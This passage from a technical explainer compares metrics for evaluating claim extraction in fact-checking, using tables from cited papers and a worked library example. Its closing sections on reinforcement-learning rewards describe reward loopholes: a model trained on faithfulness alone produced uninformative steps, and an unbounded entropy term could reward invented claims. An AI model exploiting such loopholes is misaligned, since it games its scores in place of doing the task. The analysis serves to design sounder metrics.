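Hosseini and colleagues used their formula to compare extractors on three datasets. The judge was a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned for NLI. The few-shot extractors were large models prompted with ten worked examples from ROSE, chosen for their similarity to the passage. Other extractors were fine-tuned on ROSE. For the last row, a fine-tuned Gemini Ultra extracted claims from about 226,000 synthetic texts, and the much smaller Gemma 7B was then trained on the results (distillation).

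| Source of the claims | ROSE (383 passages) | Reddit (20 passages) | Amazon (20 reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.54 | 99.22 | 99.98 |
| Gemini Pro, few-shot | 93.26 | 83.40 | 62.97 |
| Gemini Ultra, few-shot | 89.75 | 72.61 | 53.10 |
| Gemini Ultra, fine-tuned | 98.16 | 96.66 | 96.98 |
| Gemma 7B, fine-tuned | 97.48 | 98.73 | 99.99 |
| Gemma 7B, distilled from Gemini Ultra data | 98.08 | 99.96 | 99.16 |

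The distilled model beat few-shot Gemini Ultra on all three datasets, by 46 points on the Amazon reviews. The few-shot extractors did worse because they weren't trained on complete claim sets. Gemma 7B did about as well as the distilled model after plain fine-tuning on ROSE, and Gemini Ultra's scores rose to the same level once it was fine-tuned, so neither distillation nor model size explains the gap.

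A sentence can fail because of one missing phrase, so the 53.10% doesn't mean that half the facts in the reviews were missing. In the printed examples, few-shot Gemini Pro reported a charge that the civil rights organization NAACP made against a film, but left out that this was in the 1940s. It also left out that business regulations vary "from state to state". Gemini Ultra's problem with the reviews was probably more basic than missing phrases. It returned 11.6 claims per review, where people wrote 6.55, and its faithfulness also fell, to 85.09%.

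Two of the datasets are small. The 20 reviews contain 71 sentences, so each sentence accounts for about 1.4 percentage points, and the difference between 99.16% and 99.99% is less than one sentence. The gap between 53% and 99% is far too large for the small sample size to matter.

On ROSE, scores near the top of the scale are hard to interpret. Human-written claims scored 96.54%, and the fine-tuned and distilled models in the table all scored higher. The models may have left out less than the people did. When Hosseini and colleagues cleaned the data, they removed passages in which some sentence had no claim, but a sentence with only part of its content covered could remain. Alternatively, the judge may have wrongly rejected some of the human sets, and the models' wording may have suited it better. Either explanation fits the scores, so they don't show whether an extractor at 98% is better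 than one at 97%, and simply copying the source sentences would score 100%.

To check the judge, two of the authors marked whether the claims covered each of 142 sentences from the Amazon reviews. Their marks correlated with the automatic scores at 0.647. This is only moderate, given that the sample included claims from both a few-shot extractor with poor coverage and a distilled one with good coverage, a difference that should be easy to detect.

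Prompted extractors seem to have improved since then. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* reports a check of 410 extracted claims that found only three others missing. Counting claims rather than sentences makes the result look better. For example, if the 410 claims came from 130 sentences and the three omissions were in different sentences, strict coverage would be 97.7%, compared with 99.3% when counting claims.

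A prompt can also make omissions unavoidable by capping the number of claims. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a prompt that allows at most four claims per sentence and ten per answer. People found an average of 10.7 claims in the Reddit passages, so at least some of those passages would exceed the ten-claim limit.

### When leaving something out is the right thing to do

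Some extractors, such as VeriScore and Claimify, deliberately try to leave out opinions and other content that evidence couldn't confirm or refute. Strict coverage penalizes these omissions. Suppose the source sentence were "The charming library opened in 1998 and closed in 2009 because the roof leaked." Set B would no longer entail it, because neither of its claims includes the word "charming". Its score would drop from 100% to 0%, the same as if the extractor had left out the library's closure.

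Sentences that are entirely opinion lower strict coverage further, because the extractor should return no claims for them and an empty premise entails nothing. In Metropolitansky and Larson's evaluation sample, annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences. An extractor that handled every sentence correctly would therefore score at most about 63% on strict coverage, unless claims from neighboring sentences happened to entail some of the others. DnD could score much higher because it wrongly returned claims for 97% of the sentences without a factual claim.

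The remedy is to remove the unverifiable parts of the source sentence and use what remains as the hypothesis. Claimify already does this before extraction. A language model reads the sentence in context and either reports that it contains nothing verifiable, removes the unverifiable parts, or returns it unchanged. An evaluator could do the same before the coverage check and leave sentences with nothing verifiable out of the average. In the example, this step would remove the word "charming", and set B would pass again. *JointCQ* leaves the source unchanged and instructs its judge to consider only the verifiable information.

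Both versions assume that people can agree on what is verifiable. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators label 6,490 sentences as containing a factual claim or not. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round, after they discussed their disagreements. When GPT-4o broke the sentences into pieces and labeled each piece as verifiable or not, the result matched the annotators' label for the whole sentence in 81% of cases. Deciding which words to cut from a sentence is presumably harder than deciding whether it contains a factual claim.

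Cutting the wrong part of the source can hide an omission the check should find. A model might treat "because the roof leaked" as the writer's interpretation and shorten the library sentence to "It opened in 1998 and closed in 2009." Set A then gets full coverage even though it omits the reason for the closure. This error is especially likely to go unnoticed if the same model extracts the claims and rewrites the source, since it will tend to drop the same things both times.

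Some sentences also can't be divided cleanly. Metropolitansky and Larson describe one in which a man named John stresses the support he had from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". The grammar allows the quoted phrase to be read either as a fact about what John said or as the writer's own opinion.

What belongs in the verifiable part also depends on the kind of text. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to skip rhetorical flourishes and writers' emotional reactions, but only because the texts were news and Wikipedia articles. They note that such reactions may be central to other kinds of writing. The gold claims for the Amazon reviews include the opinion that a product is stylish, and a rewriting step that removed all such opinions would leave little of those reviews to cover.

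## Measuring how much of a sentence is covered

A single verdict per sentence gives sets A and C the same score, although set C omits far more, and it doesn't show what either set omits. To identify the omissions, an evaluator has to list what the sentence contains and check how much of the list the claims convey. A language model or people can write the list, and there are several ways to compare it with the claims.

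### Listing the elements of a sentence

Metropolitansky and Larson have a language model write the list. Each item is an element, meaning one distinct piece of information in the sentence. The library sentence has four:

1. The Harrow Street library opened in 1998.
2. The Harrow Street library closed in 2009.
3. The roof of the Harrow Street library leaked.
4. The Harrow Street library closed because its roof leaked.

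Set A conveys the first three of the four elements, so its element-level coverage is 75%. Set C conveys only the opening date and gets 25%. Set B gets 100% with only two claims because the judge compares each element with the whole claim set. The evaluator can also use the failed elements to identify what is missing.

The procedure uses two prompts and has four steps:

1. The model reads the source sentence in context, restates it with every reference filled in, and lists its elements. The list includes what the wording only implies, so "experts like John" yields the element that John is an expert.
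2. It labels each element as verifiable or unverifiable. If only part of an element is verifiable, as when someone is a "notable" leader of a movement, the element counts as verifiable and a note tells the judge to ignore "notable".
3. The second prompt presents the elements and the claims, and asks whether the claims state or strongly imply each element. The judge may not use outside knowledge, and an element that the claims convey only in part counts as not covered.
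4. The judge marks each covered element as explicit or implicit.

The labels then fill a table with the usual four outcomes of a classification test:

| Element | Explicitly covered | Implicitly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | true positive | true positive | false negative |
| Unverifiable | false positive | true negative | true negative |

Implicit coverage of an unverifiable element doesn't count against the extractor, because it may be a side effect of extracting a verifiable claim. In one of the prompt's examples, a claim about a company's partnerships strongly implies that the company demonstrates the power of collaboration, and no extractor could report the partnerships without implying this.

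Recall is the share of verifiable elements that the claims cover, so it corresponds to coverage. Precision is the share of positives that are true positives, and it falls when claims state unverifiable content. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate both with the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes." One extractor might return the claims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes, while another returns the claims that it has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. Both would pass a test that only checks whether an extractor noticed something verifiable in the sentence. Scored by element, the first extractor has one false positive (iconic) and two false negatives (the two numbers), so its precision and recall are both 0%, while the second scores 100% on both.

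Precision in this sense does not measure faithfulness, because an invented claim matches no element and so affects none of the four outcomes. If set B also claimed that the library had a reading room, its precision would still be 100%.

### Element-level results for four extractors

Metropolitansky and Larson measured the faithfulness of these same extractors on the Copilot answers. Specificity here is the share of unverifiable elements that an extractor did not state explicitly, and accuracy is the share of all elements that it handled correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

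| Extractor | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 96.7% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| DnD | 81.2% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 76.9% | 86.3% |
| SAFE | 81.7% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 74.6% | 84.4% |
| VeriScore | 98.6% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 64.7% | 71.5% |

DnD has the best recall, but it also states about 80% of the unverifiable elements. VeriScore states far fewer of those but misses nearly half of the verifiable elements. Many of these misses come from skipping whole sentences, since VeriScore returned no claims for 32% of the sentences in which annotators had found a factual claim. Dividing its element recall by the share of factual sentences it processed (56.1 by 67.8) suggests that it covered around 83% of the verifiable elements in those sentences. The same division gives about 93% for both Claimify and DnD. These are rough estimates, because the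 two figures come from slightly different samples and the skipped sentences may have had fewer elements.

An extractor can get a good F1 by copying every source sentence. Accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, weighted by the shares of verifiable and unverifiable elements, and DnD's scores fit only if about 79% of elements are verifiable. Copying every sentence, with the references filled in as in set D, would state all the elements explicitly. Precision would then be about 79%, recall 100% and F1 about 88%, higher than three of the four extractors.

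Two details of the test probably favor Claimify. Claimify's instructions about what counts as verifiable closely resemble those in the element prompt, including a shared worked example, and GPT-4o follows both. Metropolitansky and Larson also removed the sentences that Claimify had skipped as ambiguous, which would otherwise have lowered its recall. This removal must have had a small effect, because it took out only about another 1% of sentences after unusable text such as questions and list headings had been removed.

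A larger restriction is that all four extractors were scored only on the 81% of sentences where the element labels and the human annotators agreed on whether there was anything verifiable. This is reasonable, because a wrong label can make a correct omission count as an error. But the excluded 19% are presumably the sentences where it is hardest to decide what to extract, so scores on ordinary text would probably be lower.

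### Mistakes in the list and in the verdicts

An element list is a set of short statements that a language model has extracted from a sentence, so it can have the same faults as a claim set. Metropolitansky and Larson checked the lists for 80 sentences by hand and accepted 76. One of the other four came from a sentence saying that Google's policy of giving employees time for their own projects had led to popular products such as Gmail. The list included that the policy had led to popular products and that Gmail was a popular product, but, like set A, it omitted a link, in this case that the policy had led to Gmail.

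The library sentence shows how much the choice of list matters:

| Element list | Set A | Set C |
|---|---|---|
| opened in 1998 / closed in 2009 / roof leaked / closed because the roof leaked | 75% | 25% |
| opened in 1998 / closed in 2009 because the roof leaked | 50% | 50% |
| opened in 1998 / closed in 2009 / roof leaked | 100% | 33% |

The two-element list is accurate and complete, but it can't distinguish set A from set C. The three-element list hides set A's omission, and a model that tends to drop causal links when it extracts claims may well drop them from the list too. Using the same list for every extractor, as Metropolitansky and Larson do, makes comparisons fairer but doesn't restore a causal link that the list is missing.

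Lists can also include elements that aren't in the source sentence. One source sentence was about the culture and language of the Nyishi, a tribe in India, but its list included where the tribe lives, which came from the previous sentence. Most extractors didn't cover that element and unfairly lost credit for it.

The same review looked at the coverage verdicts for the 76 sentences with good lists. Out of 806 labels, 25 were wrong, and in 24 of those cases the judge had called an element covered when it was not. The printed examples show three causes:

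- **Outside knowledge.** The claims stated that Google's policy had led to Gmail, Google News and Google Maps. The judge accepted that it had led to some of Google's most popular products, although no claim mentioned popularity.
- **Invalid combination.** From "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical", the judge concluded that music can stimulate the release of dopamine. It could be some other chemical.
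- **Missing links.** Separate claims stated that gene therapy aims to treat genetic diseases, that it delivers corrected genes and that it targets affected cells. The element was that it treats the diseases *by* delivering the genes to those cells, and no claim made that connection.

A judge that makes the gene therapy mistake would also give set A a perfect score, even with the correct element list. The only error in the other direction was a trivial one, involving a question described as "very interesting" in the element and "interesting" in the claim.

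Nearly all of the judge's errors count an omitted element as covered, so they raise recall instead of cancelling out. Such errors can occur only on omitted elements, and most elements were probably covered, so the judge's error rate on omitted elements must be higher than the overall 3%.

### Checking coverage of gold claims

People can write the list instead. Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2025), in *Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking*, compare the extracted claims with gold claims, which human annotators wrote for the same sentence. For a gold set *G* and an extracted set *C*, their two measures are

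$$\text{Focus}(G, C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \text{Faith}(\text{concat}(G), c)$$

$$\text{Coverage}(G, C) = \text{Focus}(C, G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \text{Faith}(\text{concat}(C), g)$$

Here "concat" joins a set of claims into one text, and Faith is a score from 0 to 1 for whether that text supports a single claim. AlignScore, a small model built for this kind of comparison, calculates the score. Focus is the share of extracted claims that the gold claims support. Coverage is the share of gold claims that the extracted claims support, so the same code calculates both by swapping the two sets.

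Suppose the gold claims for the library sentence are the two claims in set B. Set A then has 100% focus but 50% coverage, because it doesn't support the gold claim about why the library closed. Set C also has 50% coverage, so coverage alone doesn't distinguish it from set A. But its focus is only 50%, because the gold claims don't support its claim about the demolition.

Now suppose that the annotator overlooked the causal link and wrote set A as the gold claims. Set A scores 100% on both measures. Set B still has full coverage, but its focus falls to 50% because the gold claims don't support "closed in 2009 because its roof leaked", which keeps the causal link from the original sentence.

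Ullrich and colleagues' dataset, FEVERFact, carries this risk. It has about 4,400 Wikipedia sentences and 17,000 gold claims, which annotators had written for the fact-checking dataset FEVER. The record of which sentence each group of claims came from was lost, so Ullrich and colleagues used an NLI model to search the likely article for the sentence that entailed the most claims in the group. In a manual check of 89 sentences, the whole group could have come from the chosen sentence in 94.4% of cases.

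The gold claims are far from complete, however. FEVER's annotators had to write two to five claims per sentence, regardless of how much it contained. Ullrich and colleagues found that the claims include only about 67% of the words in the sentences' named entities, such as people and places. They consider this good enough for a reference set and describe the measure as rough. The measure also can't detect when claims include all the names but omit a link between them. In the paper's example, the source sentence reports that Mother Teresa lived in Macedonia for eighteen years, then moved to Ireland and then to India, where she spent most of her life. The three gold claims give the places and the lengths of stay but not the order of the moves. An extractor that also omits the order can still get 100% coverage.

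The table compares automatic scores on 444 test passages with human judgments on 40 of them. QACG is an older system that writes a question about each named entity and turns the question and answer into a claim.

| Extractor | Focus, automatic | Focus, human | Coverage, automatic | Coverage, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QACG | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
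| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| T5, one claim at a time | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| T5, all claims together | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

GPT-4 Turbo's focus was low apparently because it extracted claims from all three sentences of each passage, while the gold claims cover only the middle one. Nothing in the input marked that sentence, but the fine-tuned models learned from their training data to concentrate on it. GPT-4 Turbo's automatic faithfulness score was 0.99, so its low focus doesn't mean that it made things up.

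The harmonic mean of focus and coverage puts the five extractors in the same order whether the scores are automatic or human, but coverage alone does not. On coverage, QACG ranks second by the automatic scores and fourth by the human ones, although the smaller human sample may explain some of this difference.

Scores for individual passages are much less reliable than the averages. The root mean squared error against human scores was 0.23 for focus and 0.22 for coverage. A typical sentence has four gold claims, each worth 0.25 of the coverage score, so the coverage error is nearly as large as the value of one claim. For single claims, the Brier score (the average squared gap between the judge's probability and the human label) was 0.15 for focus and 0.12 for coverage. Always answering 0.5 would give 0.25. Some of this error is unavoidable, since the annotators all agreed on only 82% of the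 coverage labels.

### Matching claims one by one

Hosseini and colleagues also use gold claims, but require each extracted claim to mean the same as a single gold claim. Their score for a gold claim *p* and an extracted claim *q* is

$$\text{BiNLI}(p, q) = \min\big(\text{NLI}(p, q),\ \text{NLI}(q, p)\big)$$

so a pair scores well only if each claim entails the other. For *k* gold claims and *k′* extracted claims, each claim takes the score of its best match in the other set:

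$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{k'}\sum_{j=1}^{k'} \max_i \text{BiNLI}(p_i, q_j) \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_j \text{BiNLI}(p_i, q_j)$$

(The paper prints "argmax" for "max". This must be a slip, because argmax would return the matching claim and not its score.)

Taking the minimum penalizes two faults. An extracted claim that combines two gold claims fails because neither gold claim entails it. An extracted claim that has lost its context fails in the other direction. For example, "They download before you can get up for a cup of coffee" doesn't entail a gold claim that begins with "The books".

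The trouble is that a good claim set can divide the same information differently. With set B as the gold claims, a perfect judge gives these scores:

| Claim set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 33% | 50% |
| Set A plus "The Harrow Street library closed because its roof leaked" | 25% | 50% |
| Set B | 100% | 100% |
| Set C | 50% | 50% |
| Set D | 0% | 0% |

Adding the missing causal claim to set A completes it but lowers its precision. The gold claim gives both the date and the reason for the closure, and no single claim in the extended set gives both. Set D conveys everything but scores zero. Set C scores higher than set A, even though set C includes a distortion and all of set A's claims are faithful.

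This affects real scores too. On the ROSE news summaries, fine-tuned Gemini Ultra had faithfulness and coverage above 98%, but only 57.6% precision and 56.5% recall under two-way matching. In one product review, an extractor lost matches because it wrote "Great options such as the stand" where the gold set had one claim about great options and another about the stand. Two-way matching can also score an extractor higher when it omits more. On the 20 Reddit passages, few-shot Gemini Pro had 83.4% coverage and a two-way F1 of 47.7%, while the Gemma model distilled from Gemini Ultra's data had almost 100% coverage but an F1 of 41.5%.

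Some of these mismatches are harmful. Hosseini and colleagues classify one example as a difference in atomicity, a sentence about the many things that both feel good and carry some risk. The extractor split it into the claims that lots of things feel good and that lots of things carry risk. Those could be entirely different things, so the score of zero seems deserved.

Two-way matching exposes copying, since returning the sentences of the ROSE summaries unchanged gives only 24.7% precision and 18.2% recall. The scores correlated fairly well with human judgments, at 0.718 for precision and 0.731 for recall. But the annotators were judging whether claims were equivalent to gold claims, so these correlations show that the judge can recognize equivalence, not that a good claim set has to match the gold one.

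People often write different claim sets for the same text. In *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025) had two annotators extract the claims worth checking from each of 120 news comments. They then paired the two annotators' claims one to one, used a language model to rate the similarity of each pair, and gave any unpaired claim a zero. The average agreement was 47.7 out of 100. The comments had about three claims each, yet the annotators' counts differed by about two on average, so some of their disagreement must be about which claims are worth checking.

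One-to-one pairing also rewards an extractor for producing the right number of claims. On another 60 comments, GPT-4o mini ranked first of four extractors, scoring 45.3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7's 41.3. When the prompt gave the number of gold claims, Sonnet's score rose to 66.9, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 51.0, the lowest of the four.

### Coverage by questions and by embeddings

Another approach is to turn the source into questions and check whether the claims answer them. For the library sentence, the questions could be when the library opened, when it closed, what was wrong with the roof and why the library closed. Set A answers all but the last, and set C answers only the first. This method detects set A's omission only if the model generates the last question and doesn't guess the answer from set A's claim about the roof.

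Ullrich and colleagues tried an older question-based method and dropped it as too noisy, because mistakes in writing the questions, answering them and combining the results all affected the score. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, had more success with language models at every step. They measure how much of a set of background texts an answer conveys, but the method would also work for a claim set and its source. They compared three versions:

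- **Entailment between single facts.** A language model splits both texts into facts and tests them in pairs. With 10 facts in the answer and 40 in the background texts, that takes 2,360 comparisons.
- **Questions.** The model writes questions from both texts, answers each question from both, and compares only the answers to the same question.
- **End to end.** One prompt asks for a list of the covered facts and a list of the missing ones.

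In a manual check of 50 cases, the output was fully correct in 48% for the entailment version, 66% for questions and 88% for the single prompt. The entailment version compares facts one pair at a time and out of context, so it can't detect information that two facts convey only together. Its low score therefore isn't evidence against using a joint premise.

The question version depended less on the choice of model. Its average score in the automatic tests had a standard deviation of 0.009 across five models, compared with 0.044 for the single prompt. With long background texts, the single prompt sometimes failed to match statements that were worded differently. This problem should matter less when the source is a single sentence.

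Embeddings can be used to measure coverage without verdicts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts are similar. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) find the most similar extracted claim for each reference claim and average the similarities to get recall. They calculate precision the same way in the other direction, and call the F1 score Semantic-F1. It gives credit for paraphrases that a comparison of words would miss.

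Sentences that state different facts can still get high similarity scores. Tran and colleagues give the example of "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution", whose similarity can be about 0.94. An extractor that drops one of these facts would lose almost none of its score. Negation is also a known weakness. Makaiová and colleagues note that "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work" are likely to get a high similarity score. Scores are therefore high even for simple methods. A program that only splits text at sentence boundaries averaged 0.811 on the *CREDENCE* benchmarks, compared with 0.905 for the best full system. In a human preference study, Semantic-F1 agreed with the majority on 45 of 82 pairs, and its advantage over word overlap was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

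*CREDENCE* is also a poor test for omissions like the one in set A. The extractor is prompted to split "A because B" into two claims, A and B, and one of the paper's benchmarks also splits its reference claims at "because". The word appears in 72% of the sentences in the 100-sentence version of that benchmark. An extractor that drops every causal link can score close to 1 there, while one that keeps the links, as set B does, may score lower.

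### Which measure to use

| Measure | What it needs | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Element-level coverage | Two language-model prompts per sentence, and a manual check of some lists | There are no gold claims and the evaluator wants to know what is missing, or the source mixes facts with opinions |
| Coverage of gold claims | Gold claims and an entailment judge | People have already decided which information matters |
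| Two-way matching | Gold claims split exactly as the extractor should split them | The claims have to follow a particular style or level of detail |
| Questions | Several language-model steps | The source is long, or the evaluator can't rely on one particular model |
| One end-to-end prompt | A strong language model, tested on similar texts | A quick list of omissions is enough |
| Embeddings | Reference claims and an embedding model | There are too many outputs to judge individually and a rough ranking will do |

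Element-level coverage is usually the best way to check extraction before fact-checking, because few texts come with gold claims and the list of missing elements shows what to fix. Manual checking is best focused on sentences with words such as "because", "before" and "if", where both the element list and the judge are most likely to miss how parts of the sentence are connected.

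## Combining the two scores and using them as training targets

An evaluator who wants one number for ranking extractors usually takes the harmonic mean of faithfulness *f* and coverage *c*:

$$F = \frac{2fc}{f + c}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score. An extractor that returns a single safe claim per sentence might get 100% for faithfulness and 10% for coverage. Their ordinary average is 55%, but their harmonic mean is 18%.

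A perfect judge gives the four claim sets for the library sentence these scores:

| Set | Faithfulness | Coverage, one verdict | Harmonic mean | Coverage by element | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 86% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 50% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| D | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a single verdict on the sentence, set A's perfect faithfulness has no effect on its harmonic mean.

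### When to keep the scores separate

A combined score doesn't show which fault an extractor has. Suppose an extractor adds two claims to set B, that the library's roof leaked and that the library had a reading room. Three of the set's four claims are then faithful and coverage is 100%, so the harmonic mean is 86%, the same as set A's. A filter can delete the unfaithful claim about the reading room before fact-checking, but no filter can restore the causal link that set A lacks.

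Anyone trying to improve an extractor therefore needs both scores, as does anyone for whom one fault is more harmful than the other. Distortions are the greater risk for a newspaper that publishes verdicts on politicians' speeches, while omissions are the greater risk for a hospital that screens a chatbot's advice for dangerous errors.

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, shows how much a ranking can depend on coverage. Language models explained strategic decisions in Formula 1 races from timing data, which determine every fact that a good explanation should include. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest share of supported statements (89%) but conveyed only 46% of the relevant facts, and it came last of six models on the harmonic mean of the two scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest share of supported statements (82%) but conveyed 84% of the facts and came first. Claude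 led by 18 points, but four other models were within about four points of Grok, so Grok's last place means little.

Papers can also report different harmonic means for the same results, depending on whether they average the scores before or after combining them. On the Amazon reviews, few-shot Gemini Pro had an average faithfulness of 99.54% and an average coverage of 62.97%. The harmonic mean of those averages is 77.1%, but Hosseini and colleagues report 71.82%, evidently because they calculate a harmonic mean for each review and then average the results. Their method can never give a higher figure than taking the harmonic mean of the averages.

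### Copying the source gets a perfect score

Set D gets 100% on both checks without any decomposition, because a text entails itself. Hosseini and colleagues included this approach as a baseline that returns each sentence of the passage as a claim. The table compares this baseline with the Gemma 7B model distilled from Gemini Ultra's data. "Combined" is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and coverage, and "gold match" is the F1 score from two-way matching with gold claims.

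| Claims | Score | ROSE | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentences | Combined | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Distilled Gemma 7B | Combined | 98.23 | 99.40 | 99.21 |
| Copied sentences | Gold match | 20.42 | 22.43 | 29.21 |
| Distilled Gemma 7B | Gold match | 55.41 | 41.46 | 53.09 |

On the combined score, copying beats the trained model on all three datasets. On ROSE it also beats the people who wrote the gold claims, who scored 97.53. Copying's match with the gold claims is low but above zero, presumably because some sentences state only one fact.

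Counting claims is an easy way to check for possible copying. The ROSE passages average 2.52 sentences but 5.84 gold claims, so an extractor that returns about one claim per sentence probably isn't splitting much. Because repeated claims raise the count and two-way matching needs gold claims, some papers add a third measure instead.

### Measuring atomicity

Ullrich and colleagues test each claim *c* with a relation extractor, a model that lists which entities in a text are related to each other:

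$$A(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |RE(c)| \le 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

RE(*c*) is the set of related pairs. The pairs have no direction, so "Trump is president of the USA" and "the USA is governed by Trump" give the same pair. Set D should fail because it relates the library to both 1998 and 2009.

An extractor can pack several facts about the same two things into one claim and still pass this test. "The council built, extended and finally closed the Harrow Street library" relates only the council and the library, so it has one pair and passes. A claim with no related pairs also passes, no matter how many adjectives it contains.

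The test had an F1 of 0.96 against human labels. People judged about 98% of the claims atomic, so a program that always answered "atomic" would score higher, at about 0.99. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the test's F1 about how well it detects claims that need splitting.

Atomicity also conflicts with coverage. In *DecomposeRL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026), a model splits a claim into questions, and the atomicity checklist penalizes conjunctions that join two sub-claims. A judge that applies such a rule to "because" will prefer set A to set B.

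### Measuring repetition

For redundancy, Ullrich and colleagues remove one claim at a time from the set *C* and ask whether the remaining claims support it:

$$\text{Red}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \text{Faith}(\text{concat}(C \setminus \{c\}),\, c)$$

Seven of the nine claims that FActScore's prompt produced about John Nash follow from the others, so their redundancy is 0.78. Ullrich and colleagues found that, of the five extractors they tested, GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest redundancy (0.14) and the T5 model that writes one claim at a time had the highest (0.59). They did not check this measure against human judgments.

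The semantic entropy in Huang's *DecMetrics* measures variety instead. An NLI model puts two claims in the same cluster if either entails the other, and the score is

$$\text{se} = -\sum_{K} P(K)\log P(K)$$

where *P*(*K*) is the share of claims in cluster *K*. If all the claims are in one cluster the entropy is 0, and if *n* claims are all in separate clusters it is log *n*.

Here are both measures for the library sentence, with a perfect judge and natural logarithms:

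| Claim set | Redundancy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0% | 1.10 |
| Set A plus "The Harrow Street library closed because its roof leaked" | 25% | 1.04 |
| Set B | 0% | 0.69 |
| Set B with each claim given twice | 100% | 0.69 |
| Set C | 0% | 0.69 |
| Set D | 0% | 0 |

Redundancy doesn't detect copying, because set D has only one claim and no others that could support it. Entropy does detect copying, as Huang points out, but it doesn't detect the repetition in the doubled set B. Adding the missing causal claim to set A makes both measures worse, because that claim entails the one about the leak.

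An extractor can repeat information without raising its measured redundancy by adding one new detail to every claim. "The Harrow Street library opened in 1998 and closed in 2009" and "The Harrow Street library opened in 1998 and had a leaking roof" have a redundancy of 0%, since neither entails the other. But both include the opening date, so if that date is wrong, the fact-checker will count the mistake twice.

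Entropy is easier to inflate, because any unrelated claim raises it, even an invented one. It can also fall sharply when claims that state different facts join the same cluster. For example, if an extractor adds "There was a library on Harrow Street" to set A, at least the opening and closure claims entail it and join its cluster.

### Training on the sum of the scores

Asking a model to be thorough doesn't reliably prevent omissions. When Santillana told five models to state every fact the race data supported, their average coverage fell from 60% to 47%. The obvious next step is to train models on the scores.

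The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs, a formula gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Any loophole in the formula then matters more, because training can push the model to exploit it. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a case from a related task, in which each sentence of a model's reasoning earned +1 if it was faithful to the given context and −1 if it was not. This reward led to steps that were correct but added no information. The paper's remedy starts by finding the most similar earlier sentence for each new one.

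Huang trained small T5 models on examples of claim sets, then by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = \alpha \cdot \text{completeness} + \beta \cdot \text{correctness} + \gamma \cdot \text{semantic entropy}$$

where completeness is coverage, correctness is faithfulness, and the three weights are 1 by default. With a perfect judge, set B gets 2.69, set A 2.10, set D 2.00 and set C 1.19. The best set comes first, but set A beats set D although it leaves out the reason for the closure.

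A worse problem is that completeness and correctness can't exceed 1, while entropy has no upper limit. A set of fifteen unrelated, invented claims would get 0 + 0 + log 15 = 2.71, slightly more than set B. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this in practice, with 24.37% completeness, 10.81% correctness and an entropy of 2.62. Its scores add up to 2.97, compared with 2.21 for the largest of Huang's trained models.

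The trained models didn't exploit this loophole, probably because the reward hardly changed them. Huang trained the largest model with the full reward, with no reward, and with one part of the reward missing:

| Reward | Completeness | Correctness | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 93.70% | 98.96% | 0.2823 |
| None (supervised training only) | 93.70% | 98.94% | 0.2534 |
| Without completeness | 93.12% | 99.21% | 0.3036 |
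| Without correctness | 94.08% | 98.76% | 0.2894 |
| Without semantic entropy | 93.64% | 98.77% | 0.2409 |

In the text, Huang reports that completeness falls without the reward, but the table lists 93.70% both with and without it. Correctness changes by 0.02 points, or about one claim in 5,000. Only the entropy rises noticeably. Leaving out one part of the reward lowers the matching score each time, but by so little that another training run might reverse the order.

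The benchmark leaves little room for improvement. Its test sources have 1.53 claims on average, so at least 47% have only one claim, and for those an exact copy is the right answer. A model would get an average entropy of 0.28 by returning two distinct claims for about 40% of sources and one claim for the rest. A benchmark of long sentences would test this reward much better.

Roy Dipta and colleagues point out that when quality scores are added, a model can make up for failing one criterion by doing better on the others. They therefore multiply three of their scores for each question, so that a zero on any of them makes the product zero. These scores measure whether the evidence can answer the question, whether the question is atomic, and whether the model's answer is correct. They still add this product to six other rewards. Multiplying wouldn't suit Huang's three scores as they stand,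 because a source with only one fact has an entropy of 0, so even a perfect extraction would get no reward.

### Training with a checklist and a fact-checker

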